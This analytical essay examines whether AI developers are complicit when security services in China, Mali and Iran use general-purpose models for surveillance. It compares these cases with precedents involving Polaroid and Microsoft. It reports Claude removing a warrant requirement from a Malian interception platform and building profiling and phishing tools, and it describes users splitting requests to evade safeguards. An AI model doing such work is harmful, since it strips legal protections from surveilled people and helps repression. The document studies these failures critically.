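The number of published cases is weak evidence of how common such use is. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalog of failures by AI agents, cautions that counts of disclosed incidents depend on who publishes them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) similarly notes that the number of accounts Anthropic bans depends partly on how much the company spends on detection. A developer that never looks for police users will report none, and agencies that run open-weight models on their own computers won't appear in any developer's records.

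OpenAI called its 2025 surveillance cases a "limited snapshot" and thought they reflected use by individuals rather than large-scale adoption by institutions. The internal manual and daily reports in Anthropic's cases are evidence that at least a few offices had adopted chatbots at an institutional level by 2026, but they don't show how many others had.

A provider also depends heavily on what users choose to tell the chatbot. An official who reports to superiors has a motive to exaggerate. OpenAI says it cannot prove or disprove everything the law enforcement user claimed, but it matched several claims to public evidence. For example, the user named an unusual hashtag from the campaign against Takaichi, and investigators found it on several platforms. Voice of America had also reported in 2023 that false news of Jie's death was spreading on the Chinese internet.

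Some of the activity achieved very little, according to the same user's figures. One update recorded more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 received over 300 shares or comments. A large number of dossiers could likewise have little effect if nobody reads them.

There is little outside confirmation of Anthropic's cases. Three researchers at Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital surveillance, published an analysis in October 2026. According to *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), every case they discuss comes from Anthropic's own report, so their analysis adds expert judgment but not a second source.

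According to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*, China's foreign ministry said an earlier Anthropic report about hacking made accusations without evidence. Anthropic has reasons to publish dramatic cases, since they make its models look powerful and its investigators look vigilant. But it has much less reason to invent embarrassing details, such as Claude's help in choosing ten people for the police to control, so those details deserve more trust.

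### No matched agency

None of these reports compares an agency that used a chatbot with a similar one that used purpose-built software. Such a comparison would require knowing how many dissidents each agency identified, how often it was wrong and what it did to the people it found. No developer has access to that information.

The known cases are a poor substitute because some of the users combined a chatbot with other tools or with a large staff.

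| Case | Main work done by the model | Other resources | Reported effect on the targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious affairs desk (GTG-14020) | Translating, summarizing, drafting dossiers | None described | None |
| Stability maintenance (GTG-14021) | Writing daily reports, naming ten people for "control" | Government surveillance database | None |
| Briefings on foreign news (GTG-14022) | Scoring and rewriting articles | None described | None |
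| Uyghurs in Syria (GTG-14010) | Profiling people, writing to them in Arabic | Separate software to extract chats in bulk | Attempts to recruit them |
| Law enforcement user of ChatGPT | Editing status reports | Hundreds of staff, locally run models | Harassment, lost followers, restricted accounts |

The codes are Anthropic's labels for the groups it tracks. The effects listed in the last row are based largely on the user's claims, and most of the harassment came from staff and from tools other than ChatGPT.

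When tools work together, a supplier's records can greatly overstate what its product added. Suppose a police unit can write 10 reports a week with neither tool, 20 with only a chatbot, 30 with only a surveillance database and 200 with both. The chatbot adds 10 reports for a unit without the database but 170 for a unit that has it. Having both tools adds 190 reports, of which 160 depend on the combination and cannot be credited to either tool alone. The chatbot company's logs would still show all 200 as drafted by its model.

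The example also shows that a chatbot could be extremely useful without that being evidence for premise 2. In these made-up figures, the database adds slightly more reports than the chatbot, whether the unit has neither tool (20 against 10) or already has the other one (180 against 170). In reality, the chatbot might add more, especially for an agency that already has plenty of data and nobody to read it, but the developers' reports don't include the data needed to calculate this.

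They also leave out most of what happened to the targets. Anthropic does not report whether the police summoned any of the ten citizens, stopped them from petitioning or put them under closer watch. The police may already have been watching all of them. A student at a police academy produced the list, and it isn't clear that any officer received it.

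## General-purpose models that wrote custom surveillance software

Some security services and their contractors used Claude to build surveillance software as well as to read posts and write reports. Anthropic describes three such cases from the first seven months of 2026. One user built a platform for Mali's intelligence service, two Iranian security units built tools for their own work, and a commercial vendor was preparing a product that probably had customers in the Gulf. In these cases, an unmodified model wrote the kind of purpose-built tools that the objection contrasts it with, which makes it harder to say that nobody on the supplier's side customized anything.

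### The platform in Mali

One Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, built Lakana 360, a system for Mali's state intelligence service, the ANSE. It monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks and collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It can also recognize people by voice after they change SIM cards, flag those who use encryption, and match people against the national biometric registry. According to Al-Monitor's *Weapons, spyware and AI scams* (2026), the subscriber used Claude Code, the same programming tool that the cyber police unit in China used.

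Malian law requires a court order before certain surveillance records can be disclosed. One component of Lakana 360 writes an intelligence dossier on any phone number an officer enters, and Claude removed the component's warrant requirement at the user's request. The check is now off by default, and the system keeps its data indefinitely. The removal of the check is the best evidence of purpose in the case. An interception system has legitimate uses, such as tapping a kidnapper's phone under a court order, but removing the check mainly helps officers who have no order.

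Claude wrote the software, but it does not write the dossiers. The finished platform runs on the customer's own premises with language models installed there, which Anthropic does not name. When the company banned the consultant's account, it stopped further design work but could not switch off the platform. (How much Claude's help mattered, if other models could have replaced it, is a separate question.)

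Anthropic calls Claude the project's "primary engineering workforce" but does not say how long the work took or how many engineers Claude replaced. It does not connect the platform to any arrest, but it cites findings by the US State Department and Human Rights Watch that Malian security services have detained and abducted opposition figures and journalists. In June 2026 the authorities jailed two more journalists for criticizing the military government, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *In Mali, 2 more journalists arrested under cybercrime law for criticizing authorities* (2026). Both men had appeared on a television show days earlier, so the police could find them without intercepting anything. A platform like Lakana 360 would be more useful for finding out who had been talking to them.

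### Two Iranian units and one case file

The two Iranian units used 16 Claude accounts between them. Anthropic is highly confident that the units belonged to paramilitary and domestic security bodies. Both entered the information they collected into a shared system called Arman. Each person's file in Arman contained their national identity number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, along with a tab labeled "action".

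One unit belonged to an organization that had seven departments and offices across Iran's provinces and claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a single year. The unit gave Claude the code behind Arman and had it build a web interface for the system. It also used Claude to analyze 155,216 tweets and map the connections between accounts, which produced a list of 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. At ten seconds a tweet, one person would need about 430 hours just to read them. But software for mapping social networks existed long before chatbots, so part of Claude's contribution was probably that the unit didn't have to find someone who could set it up.

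The other unit, in Qom, used Claude for software engineering. Its main product was a Firefox extension that looked like a tool for checking prayer times but secretly collected the identities of social media users. A member of the unit used it on a large scale. The unit also built tools to identify users of a messaging service and to find the person behind a phone number, and other operators used these tools to profile Iranians.

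Anthropic found that the two units shared no code or staff, but both had used Claude to fix the same problems with Arman. A vendor whose engineers repaired the same police database at two provincial offices would soon understand what it was for. Claude could do both jobs without anyone at Anthropic noticing the connection until investigators looked for it.

### A vendor's pilot project

In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was using Claude to build a commercial surveillance platform. Anthropic attributes the work to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor, or to someone acting on its behalf. The platform sorted social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf region into six groups, including clerical, military and youth, and recorded their locations and whether they supported the government. The user gave Claude about 25 posts at a time and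 asked for each writer's location, demographic group and political leanings. The platform also produced briefings in formal Arabic that resembled government reports.

*When your “friends” spy on you*, a 2023 investigation by the journalism network Forbidden Stories, had already described an S2T brochure found among more than 500,000 leaked Colombian military documents. The brochure advertised fake accounts for influence operations and a phishing tool that installs malware remotely. The journalists traced it to S2T by comparing its graphics and technical descriptions with the company's website, and S2T did not respond to their questions. Anthropic says the brochure closely matches what it observed, but doesn't explain how it linked the account to S2T. Anthropic caught the project at the pilot stage and found no evidence that anyone had used the later stages, such as phishing, against real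 people.

The customization test works well for S2T. If the attribution is right, the company chose the six groups and the style of the briefings to suit its customers, and its business is selling such products. The test would apply to the consultant in Mali for the same reason. It is harder to apply to the company that supplied the model both of them used.

### Why requests for software got through

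In the Iranian case, Claude refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but Anthropic's safeguards let through many requests for surveillance software. Anthropic reports this contrast only for Iran and doesn't say how many requests of each kind there were. The refusals were also incomplete, since Claude helped pick out the 39 opposition accounts.

A likely reason is that large programs consist of ordinary parts. A web page that displays personal records looks much the same whether it is for a hospital or a paramilitary unit, whereas a request to profile a named dissident reveals its purpose. Some users deliberately hide their purpose. Al-Monitor describes a group in northern Yemen that split its missile work across separate conversations with Claude to avoid detection. But resemblance to ordinary software can't explain every request that Claude fulfilled. The Qom unit also had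 Claude build a phishing page to collect national identity numbers, and a hospital would have no innocent use for such a page.

The imbalance matters because software can be used repeatedly. Suppose a model refuses nine out of ten requests to profile a dissident but writes a program that uses a local model to profile them. A user who wants 1,000 profiles gets 100 by asking for them directly and all 1,000 by asking for the program.

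OpenAI has seen the same division between building a tool and running it. OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes a user, probably in China, who had ChatGPT debug code for a social media monitoring tool. According to its promotional material, the tool looked for calls to join human rights protests and passed the results to Chinese authorities. The code mostly specified a small open-weight model from Meta for the analysis, and OpenAI saw no sign that the tool ran on OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes this pattern as typical of users developing such tools.

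The distinction between building and operating helps describe what a provider could see, but it is a poor guide to how much the provider's product contributed. Claude did none of the monitoring in Mali, but it may have contributed more there than in any of the cases where it worked as an analyst.

### The user as customizer

It is most natural to say that the consultant customized Lakana 360, because the consultant decided what the platform would do and asked Claude to remove the warrant check. Anthropic supplied the same model it supplied to everyone else.

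On this view, Claude resembles a compiler, a program that translates a programmer's code into instructions a computer can run. Every program a compiler produces is different, and some are spyware, but nobody thinks the compiler's makers customized the spyware.

The comparison to a compiler is right about who supplied the purpose but misleading about who did the work. A programmer has to design a program in detail before a compiler is useful, whereas the consultant could describe a feature and leave much of the design to Claude. The makers of a compiler also have no practical way to refuse a job, because the compiler runs on the programmer's machine and cannot distinguish a payroll system from a blacklist. Anthropic, by contrast, trains Claude to refuse some kinds of work and can close a user's account.

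If the user did all the customizing, the objection is just as strong. Anthropic passes the strict test even though its model did most of the engineering on a platform that covers a whole country. A defender of the test can reply that the consultant still fails it, so the test doesn't miss the case entirely.

But the consultant is doing alone work that would ordinarily take a team, and any member of a team might refuse or talk to a journalist. Suppose a platform needs 20 engineers, and each independently has a 5% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, compared with 5% for a single consultant. Colleagues influence each other, so the real difference is probably smaller. Still, a rule that applies only to the last human in the chain will often apply to someone who has already decided to go ahead.

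The defender has a better reply in Lepora and Goodin's measure of causal closeness. A police officer who has a chatbot sort believers has little left to do before the arrests. But after Claude writes a platform, someone must still install it and connect it to the phone networks, and officers must choose whom to look up. In Mali, Claude was in the position of the database company, contributing more than an analyst would but at a greater distance from the harm.

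### The model as customizer

If the consultant had instead hired a foreign software firm, and one of its engineers had removed the warrant check, the customization test would apply to the firm because it would have adapted its service to the wrongful use. Claude did the same job on the same instructions and gave the consultant code that no other subscriber received. Since the test covers services as well as products, Anthropic's product arguably customized the platform, and the test would then apply to Anthropic.

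The web interface for Arman strengthens this case because its files have a place for a person's beliefs, which is very close to a police database with a field for a banned religion. If a software company's employees had written the interface, the victims' complaint would resemble the one against IBM over South African identity documents.

The table compares Claude with a compiler, a contractor, and a model the user has downloaded, but not with an employee.

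| | Compiler | Human contractor | Hosted model | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the purpose | User | Client | User | User |
| Who works out most of the design | User | Contractor | Often the model | Often the model |
| Does a person at the supplier learn the purpose? | No | Usually | Only if someone reviews the activity | No |
| Can the supplier decline the job? | No | Yes | Yes, through refusals or a ban | Only through training before release |

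When a model customizes software, the supplier's staff may never read the request, so customization is no longer good evidence of what the supplier knew. An employee who notices something alarming can tell a manager, but a model can do so only if the company has built a channel for it. Without one, treating Claude's understanding of a request (in whatever sense a model understands anything) like an employee's knowledge would make the company answerable for millions of conversations that none of its staff has seen.

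Under the strict test, customization is necessary for complicity but not sufficient. If Claude's work counts as customization, the test no longer rules out Anthropic's complicity, which then depends on other conditions, such as knowledge and substantial effect. In these cases the test is less under-inclusive than the objection claims, but it also does less to determine whether a company is complicit.

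Many people who rely on customization, though, treat it as a sign of guilt, not just a necessary condition. By that standard, developers would be guilty of work they neither knew about nor wanted. If a provider's model completes 10 million programming tasks a day and one in a million serves repression, the provider would count as customizing ten repressive tools every day without knowing which ones. The developer of a downloaded model would be even worse off, because it would count as customizing tools for years on computers it can't access.

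The test would also no longer be easy to follow, because a company cannot know in advance what its model will write for each customer.

A defender could avoid these results by requiring that a person at the supplier deliberately did the adapting. EFF's position already includes a similar requirement, since it would hold companies liable when they "purposefully" build customized technologies. This would clear Anthropic in all three cases, which seems right as long as Anthropic did not know about them.

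A supplier could escape the amended test by automating its engineers' jobs. If the company that sold the police their database of residents replaced its engineers with a coding model, the police could request a religion field through an order form, and the model could add it overnight without anyone at the company reading the order. The police would get the same database as before, but nobody at the company would have deliberately customized it. Most people would think the company should have read its orders. This judgment is about what the company could and should have known, and it does not depend on whether a person or a model wrote the code.

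### Adaptation as a standard function

The remaining possibility is that asking who customized the tool no longer distinguishes between suppliers. People pay for a coding model to adapt its work to each request. If that counts as customization, every developer of a coding model customizes all the time, and if it doesn't, no developer that sells only a standard service ever does.

If code written to order is a customized service, a dossier written to order seems to be one too. The religious affairs desk in China got files that followed its own templates and used its own vocabulary. A firm of human analysts that wrote such files would certainly have adapted its service to the client. The test covers services, so it applies even if a dossier is only the result of using a tool and not a tool itself. Anyone who says that Claude customized Lakana 360 should probably say that it customized the dossiers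 too, which would leave hardly any unmodified models for the objection to be about.

The test still distinguishes S2T from Anthropic, because people at S2T would have had to decide what their surveillance product was for. It would also apply to a model developer whose staff trained a special version for an interior ministry or helped the ministry write the model's instructions.

However, the customization test cannot distinguish culpable developers from others that also sell everyone the same service. It would treat Anthropic, which banned the consultant in Mali, the same as a provider that understood the request to remove the warrant check and kept the account open for the subscription fee.

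## Whether the repression would have happened without the supplier

Anthropic banned the consultant in Mali, but the surveillance platform runs without Claude, so the ban did not stop it. If users can replace a banned supplier this easily, the repression might have happened without that supplier. The law does not require assistance to be indispensable. But if net uplift is the right measure of contribution, an unmodified model's contribution depends on what else a security service could use.

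### An office with three products to choose from

Suppose an office writes 300 dossiers a month by hand. It would write 600 with a purpose-built tool, 2,400 with the best free open-weight model, or 3,000 with a frontier model (one of the most capable models available). The office uses one product at a time.

| Product | Dossiers a month | Uplift | Net uplift before the free model existed | Net uplift now |
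|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built tool | 600 | 300 | 0, or 300 if the office cannot get a frontier model | 0 |
| Frontier model | 3,000 | 2,700 | 2,400 | 600 |
| Free open-weight model | 2,400 | 2,100 | Not applicable | 0, or 1,800 if the office cannot get a frontier model |

Before the free model existed, losing the frontier model would have cut the office's output by 80%, so the frontier model's supplier was decisive. Now losing it would cut output by 20%. People could disagree about whether that makes the repression "much smaller", but the 600 lost dossiers are as many as the office could write in a month with the purpose-built tool.

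The tool now adds nothing, because the office would do better with the free model. The customization test therefore still fails here when contribution is measured by net uplift. The frontier company still contributes more than the vendor that did customize, but by much less than the difference between their uplift figures.

This result depends on the tool doing the same job as the models. A language model can't replace a system that taps phones, and customization often makes a product harder to replace. An office that loses its chatbot can paste the same instructions into another one, but it may need new engineers if it loses the vendor of its customized database. Net uplift therefore tends to support the objection when both products read and write text, and to support the customization test when the purpose-built product does something else.

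### Where users go when a supplier stops

Axios reported Jacob Klein's description of users switching to open-source models, but not how many switched, whether any worked for security services, or how well the replacements performed.

Some users already have access to another model before a supplier refuses them. The campaign against Sanae Takaichi went ahead after ChatGPT refused to plan it, and according to CyberScoop, the group had probably used a different model to prepare it. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) describes Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT to research phishing automation they wanted to run on the Chinese model DeepSeek.

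Chinese agencies have many domestic models to choose from. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, collects procurement documents, police announcements and state media reports about these models. A county police bureau in Gansu said its DeepSeek platform could analyze suspects' movements and vehicle characteristics. Prison administrators in Fujian said they were using DeepSeek to build a "knowledge graph" of prisoners from their communications, family backgrounds and risk assessments. By October 2024, 89 judicial bodies had deployed Spark, a language model from the Chinese company iFlyTek. Local authorities are also adding language models to old surveillance cameras, according to a Financial Times review of procurement documents described in The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance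 apparatus*.

These announcements may make the systems look better than they are. Ryan and colleagues warn that agencies and vendors both have a motive to exaggerate. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, concluded that most police applications were still pilots and that police mostly used DeepSeek to draft documents and do other basic tasks. Their only source for the point about basic tasks is a 2024 book, which is weak evidence because it predates the police announcements of 2025. But even if they are right, drafting documents was also much of what Claude did for the Chinese users whom Anthropic banned, and a model doesn't have to be impressive to replace Claude for that work.

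Those users chose Claude even though they could have used domestic models, and in two of the stability maintenance cases they connected through the same commercial VPN. They presumably found Claude better or more convenient, so its net uplift was probably above zero. However, a VPN and a subscription cost very little, so their choice is almost no evidence of how much better it was.

The substitutes are worst in some of the languages spoken by the people China represses most. Ryan and colleagues found that DeepSeek and most other commercial Chinese models handle Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean poorly, because so few people in China speak them that companies have little reason to invest. A foreign model that read Uyghur well could therefore give police in Xinjiang far more net uplift than it would give police in Shanghai. None of Anthropic's cases tests this, since the user who targeted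 Uyghurs in Syria mainly needed help with Arabic.

The Chinese state is trying to close the gap by funding a laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing that develops models in all four languages, partly to monitor public opinion. If the laboratory succeeds, the police will have a purpose-built substitute for a general-purpose model, and the customization test would apply to whoever built it.

### Whether a lag of a few months matters

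Open-weight models are generally some months behind the best closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a general index. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in early 2026.

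Other tests give longer lags. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for Epoch AI, compares models' hacking abilities. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts the lag at four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not, so the private results may be a better guide to unfamiliar work. No published estimate seems to cover surveillance analysis.

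The lag of open models matters only if the job needs a frontier model. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimates the lag at 4.4 months but says that on tasks of under eight hours, "either model does the job." Mozilla promotes open source, so it has a reason to make the gap look small. Still, translating a sermon or drafting a short biography takes a person much less than eight hours.

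Anthropic's cases are better evidence, because the surveillance users used no model more capable than Opus. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, on a general text leaderboard. Moonshot planned to release the model's parameters on July 27. So by about the time Anthropic closed the last of these accounts, anyone with enough computing power could probably download and run a model that was just as good at routine analysis. Open-weight models also did well on at least one harder task, Wen and Li's test of identifying people from interviews.

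The lag matters more for work that older models do badly, such as identifying the author of a single anonymous text, and perhaps for engineering a national interception system. It also matters when the police are in a hurry. If the free model in the example needs three months to catch up with the frontier model, the frontier company adds 600 dossiers a month during that time, or 1,800 in all. The police could then find and arrest a dissident in September whom they could not have found with the free model until December.

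On the other hand, the office may run out of targets. If it wants only 2,000 dossiers a month, the free model is already enough, and the frontier model's net uplift is zero however large the lag.

### Several suppliers, none of them decisive

Now suppose two companies sell equally good frontier models and the office subscribes to both. If either company closed the office's account, the office would use the other's model and still write 3,000 dossiers, so neither company alone makes a difference. But if both did, the office would write only 2,400.

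In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit discusses a simpler case in which two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shooter changed whether he died, so if only the effects of each separate act count, neither harmed him. Parfit considers this reasoning a mistake in "moral mathematics". He argues that an act that makes no difference by itself can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone.

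Parfit also keeps bystanders out of the set. He says that the people who together do the harm are the smallest group such that, if they had all acted differently, the harm would not have happened. Both shooters belong to that group, but someone who stood nearby and cheered does not.

His principle can be applied to the dossiers in layers, if all the suppliers have made their products available to the office:

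| Dossiers a month | Who would have to withdraw to prevent them |
|---|---|
| 2,401 to 3,000 | Both frontier companies |
| 601 to 2,400 | Both frontier companies and the free model's developer |
| 301 to 600 | All of these and the vendor of the purpose-built tool |

Each frontier company belongs to the groups responsible for 2,700 dossiers, the free model's developer to those responsible for 2,100, and the tool's vendor to the group responsible for 300. These numbers match the uplift figures. Parfit did not propose this calculation, and belonging to a group does not make a company answerable for the group's whole effect. But if his principle is right, uplift measures involvement better than a defender of the test would like, because the availability of substitutes no longer reduces a supplier's involvement.

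Another of Parfit's examples favors the defender. A hundred miners are trapped, and four people standing on a platform can raise them to safety. You could be one of the four, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself. If you go elsewhere, a fifth person will take your place. Parfit says you should save the ten. If you credited yourself with a quarter of the rescue, you would stay, because 25 lives are more than ten, and the ten would die even though the miners would have lived without you.

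The example shows that substitutes matter when someone is choosing where to be useful. It is less helpful to a company that wants to keep selling to the police, because the company only wants the subscription fee and isn't leaving one rescue for another.

The two shooters also differ from many real sales because both of them fired, which philosophers call overdetermination. If one company sells to the police and another merely would have, that is preemption, and it seems odd to count the second company among those who did the harm. Real operations can involve both. Axios reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had each caught the same user, who seems to have been using both companies' models. That user might have managed with either one alone.

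### "Someone else would have sold it"

The excuse that someone else would have sold the product usually arises in cases of preemption. One problem with this excuse is that every seller can use it at once. If a client has two willing hitmen, each can truthfully say that the other would have taken the job. It would be strange if neither were responsible, and stranger if each became less responsible as more hitmen became available. Likewise, an AI company should not count as innocent just because its competitors were willing to make the same sale.

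The British philosopher Bernard Williams gave a harder example in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, an unemployed chemist, opposes chemical and biological weapons but is offered a job researching them. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research more zealously. Williams thought that a theory that looks only at outcomes leaves out the special responsibility each of us has for what we do ourselves. A company has less claim than George to a conscience that needs protecting, but the people who run it and decide whether to sell have consciences too.

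George's case also suggests a better version of the excuse, that the replacement would be worse. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation in which GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, refused none of the hacking or risky biology tasks it received. If a hosted provider bans a police unit, the unit may move to a model that refuses less and that nobody outside can monitor. But this is a reason to keep serving the police only if the provider uses its position to refuse requests, warn victims or gather evidence.

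The excuse may also be false. A supplier seldom knows what a customer would do if cut off. Suppose a frontier company estimates that if it bans the office, there is a 60% chance the office will switch to an equally good competitor, a 30% chance it will use the free model, and a 10% chance it will lack the computers to run that model and fall back on the purpose-built tool. The ban would then prevent an expected 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 600 + 0.1 × 2,400 = 420 dossiers a month. Although the company is probably replaceable, its expected contribution is larger than the tool vendor's would be even if the office had no alternative to the tool. Time lost in switching would add to the figure, although instructions written in plain language are easy to move.

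If the repression would have happened without the supplier, a ban may achieve little, which matters to a government deciding which exports to restrict. The same point is a much weaker defense of the supplier, because it doesn't change what the supplier has already done. On Lepora and Goodin's account, substitutes reduce the blame for a contribution but don't stop it from being complicity, which seems about right.

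### Models that nobody can withdraw

A hosted provider can close an account at any time, but the developer of an open-weight model decides whether to supply it only once, when it releases the parameters. The developer might therefore seem to be the decisive supplier.

In the example, the open-weight developer's release makes a difference only if the frontier companies all refuse to serve the office. While the office has a frontier model, the free one adds nothing. Without a frontier model, the office can produce 1,800 more dossiers a month with the free model than with the purpose-built tool. The release also makes the frontier companies' refusals less effective, because together they could prevent 2,400 dossiers a month before it and only 600 afterward.

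But a permanent release may make a difference only for a short time. Suppose another developer would have released an equally good model two months later. The first developer then makes a difference of 1,800 × 2 = 3,600 dossiers at this office, and more at every other office in the same position. After those two months, the police would have had a free model anyway.

Raschka's figures give a rough estimate of how much difference withholding a real model would have made. Moonshot released the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 on the index, on November 4, 2026. Amazon released those of Ergo, which scored 323, on December 1. If Moonshot had withheld its model and Amazon had still released Ergo, users would have waited 27 days for a slightly worse model. They would have lost nothing on tasks that earlier open-weight models already did well.

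The permanence matters more for open-weight developers as a group. Developers who have released their parameters cannot stop contributing, even if they all regret the release, whereas two hosted providers that jointly sustain an office's output could both stop tomorrow. In Lepora and Goodin's terms, the open-weight developers' contribution is larger because it is irreversible, but smaller because it is far removed from any particular arrest. The platform in Mali probably runs on open-weight models. If so, the intelligence service could replace its current model with another free one, so no single developer is decisive for the dossiers, though all the developers of good enough open-weight models together may well be.

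## Suppliers of general-purpose products who learned of repressive use

A company that still fills a customer's orders or runs the servers can stop supplying that customer, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot do so after release. Polaroid and Microsoft each had to decide whether to stop supplying an ordinary product after learning of reports that a government was using it for repression. Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War is instead about whether to agree in advance to every lawful use, and nobody has shown that the department intended a repressive use.

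### Polaroid's instant cameras

Under apartheid, Black South Africans had to carry a passbook, a 20-page document that recorded where they lived and where they could work or visit. Anyone caught without it faced a heavy fine or up to a month of hard labor, according to Science Friday's *How Two African-American Employees Exposed Polaroid’s Role In Apartheid South Africa*. The government used Polaroid products to make the photograph in each passbook. African Activist Archive's *Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement* recounts how two Black Polaroid employees, Caroline Hunter and Ken Williams, discovered this in 1970 and founded the movement to stop it.

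Polaroid's cameras and film were ordinary consumer products. The company also made the ID-2, which photographed a person and issued a plastic identity card. Science for the People's *Polaroid Fires Workers*, an activist account from the time, reports that Polaroid introduced the ID-2 at an international police convention in 1966. The ID-2 was therefore built for identifying people, though not for apartheid in particular.

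Polaroid and the activists disagreed about what the company had sold. The activists said the government was using the ID-2 to produce passbooks for 15 million people. Polaroid said it had already prohibited the sale of its identification system for that program, according to the Harvard Crimson's *Polaroid Stops Selling Its Film Products To South Africa* (1970). Both could be partly right, since officials could have used ordinary cameras or bought through someone else. Facing History & Ourselves' *What Is Ethical?* describes a contract between Polaroid and the government to produce the photographs, which would be closer to an adapted service. But none of these accounts describes Polaroid changing a camera for the passbooks. The government supplied the rest of the document and the police who checked it.

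Science for the People's *Actions at Polaroid* records that on October 8, 1970, the workers demanded that Polaroid disengage from South Africa completely. More than 200 people, mostly employees, attended a rally. Two weeks later the company announced that it would stop sales that might directly or indirectly serve apartheid. In January 1971 it presented its new policy as an experiment. Its South African distributor, Frank & Hirsch, would stop selling to the government, continue selling to private customers, and improve the pay and training of its Black employees. Polaroid fired Hunter over the protests.

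In 1977 the Boston Globe reporter Robert Lenzner revealed that Polaroid's distributor had been breaking the agreement not to sell to the government. Polaroid's managers denied knowing about it, and on November 21 the company cut all business ties with South Africa. It was the first major American firm to leave for political reasons, according to *Polaroid presence in South Africa*, which describes a broadcast on the case.

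Polaroid's withdrawal did not end the passbooks, which lasted until 1986. It probably had a larger effect on other companies and on universities, where the protest helped inspire campaigns to sell shares in firms that did business in South Africa.

The strict customization test would clear Polaroid for the whole period unless the reported contract counts as an adapted service. That seems wrong for any sales it made to the passbook program after its own employees had explained what the photographs were for. Its position from 1971 to 1977 is harder to judge. It had ordered the sales to stop and may not have known that they continued. But it had left the matter to a distributor that earned money from each sale, and checking the invoices would have taken little effort. In Lepora and Goodin's terms, Polaroid could have known, and after 1970 it probably should have known.

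### Microsoft's cloud

Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, rents storage and computing power to businesses, hospitals and governments. On August 6, 2025, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic intelligence agency, was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Azure had enough storage for the unit to keep the calls of ordinary people as well as suspects, and to search them later. Sources in the unit said officers had used the recordings to prepare airstrikes and to find material for blackmailing or detaining people. The Israeli military said its work with private companies was legally supervised.

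The customization test depends heavily on how much of the engineering was specific to Unit 8200. According to the investigation, which drew on leaked Microsoft documents, the unit's commander met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021 and won his support for moving intelligence material to the cloud. Microsoft engineers then worked closely with the unit on a segregated area of Azure with extra security measures that met the unit's requirements. This was customization for one customer, but the reporting does not show that Microsoft wrote software for intercepting calls or choosing targets.

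This help is difficult to quantify. The same news organizations had reported in January 2025 that Israel's defense ministry bought about 19,000 hours of Microsoft engineering support after the war in Gaza began. That equals ten engineers working full time for a year, at 1,900 hours each. But the figure covers the whole military, and nobody has published Unit 8200's share.

Microsoft adapted its service for the customer, but it is unclear whether it did so for the wrongful use. A bank might also ask for a segregated and heavily protected area. But the extra security mattered to the surveillance if the unit would not have put secret recordings in an ordinary cloud account. A defender of the customization test would have to decide whether "for the wrongful use" means that the adaptation made the use possible or that the engineers had the use in mind.

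Microsoft said Nadella had not known what kind of data the unit would store, and the company had been unaware of any surveillance of civilians. One source told the reporters that the unit had mentioned audio files when it asked for storage space, and the source thought the implication was obvious. Some employees in Israel may therefore have known more than headquarters. After earlier reporting and staff protests, Microsoft had already reviewed the Israeli military's use of its products, and it announced in May 2025 that it had found no evidence that anyone had used them to harm people in Gaza.

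After the August report, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to help with a second review and said that its terms of service prohibited storing calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians. On September 25, 50 days after the report, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled the subscriptions involved but kept its other business with the ministry, including cybersecurity work.

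Smith said the reviewers had not read the customer's data. They relied on Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts and internal messages. This means that a cloud provider can learn a good deal about a customer without opening any files, and that Microsoft had most of this evidence before any journalist contacted it.

The recordings may have been gone by the time Microsoft acted. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved them out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, and that sources expected it to use Amazon's cloud instead. If so, the unit lost some time and money because of the withdrawal but kept its archive intact. The withdrawal still ended Microsoft's role in storing the recordings and showed that a provider could withdraw particular services without cutting off an entire ministry.

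### Anthropic and the Department of War

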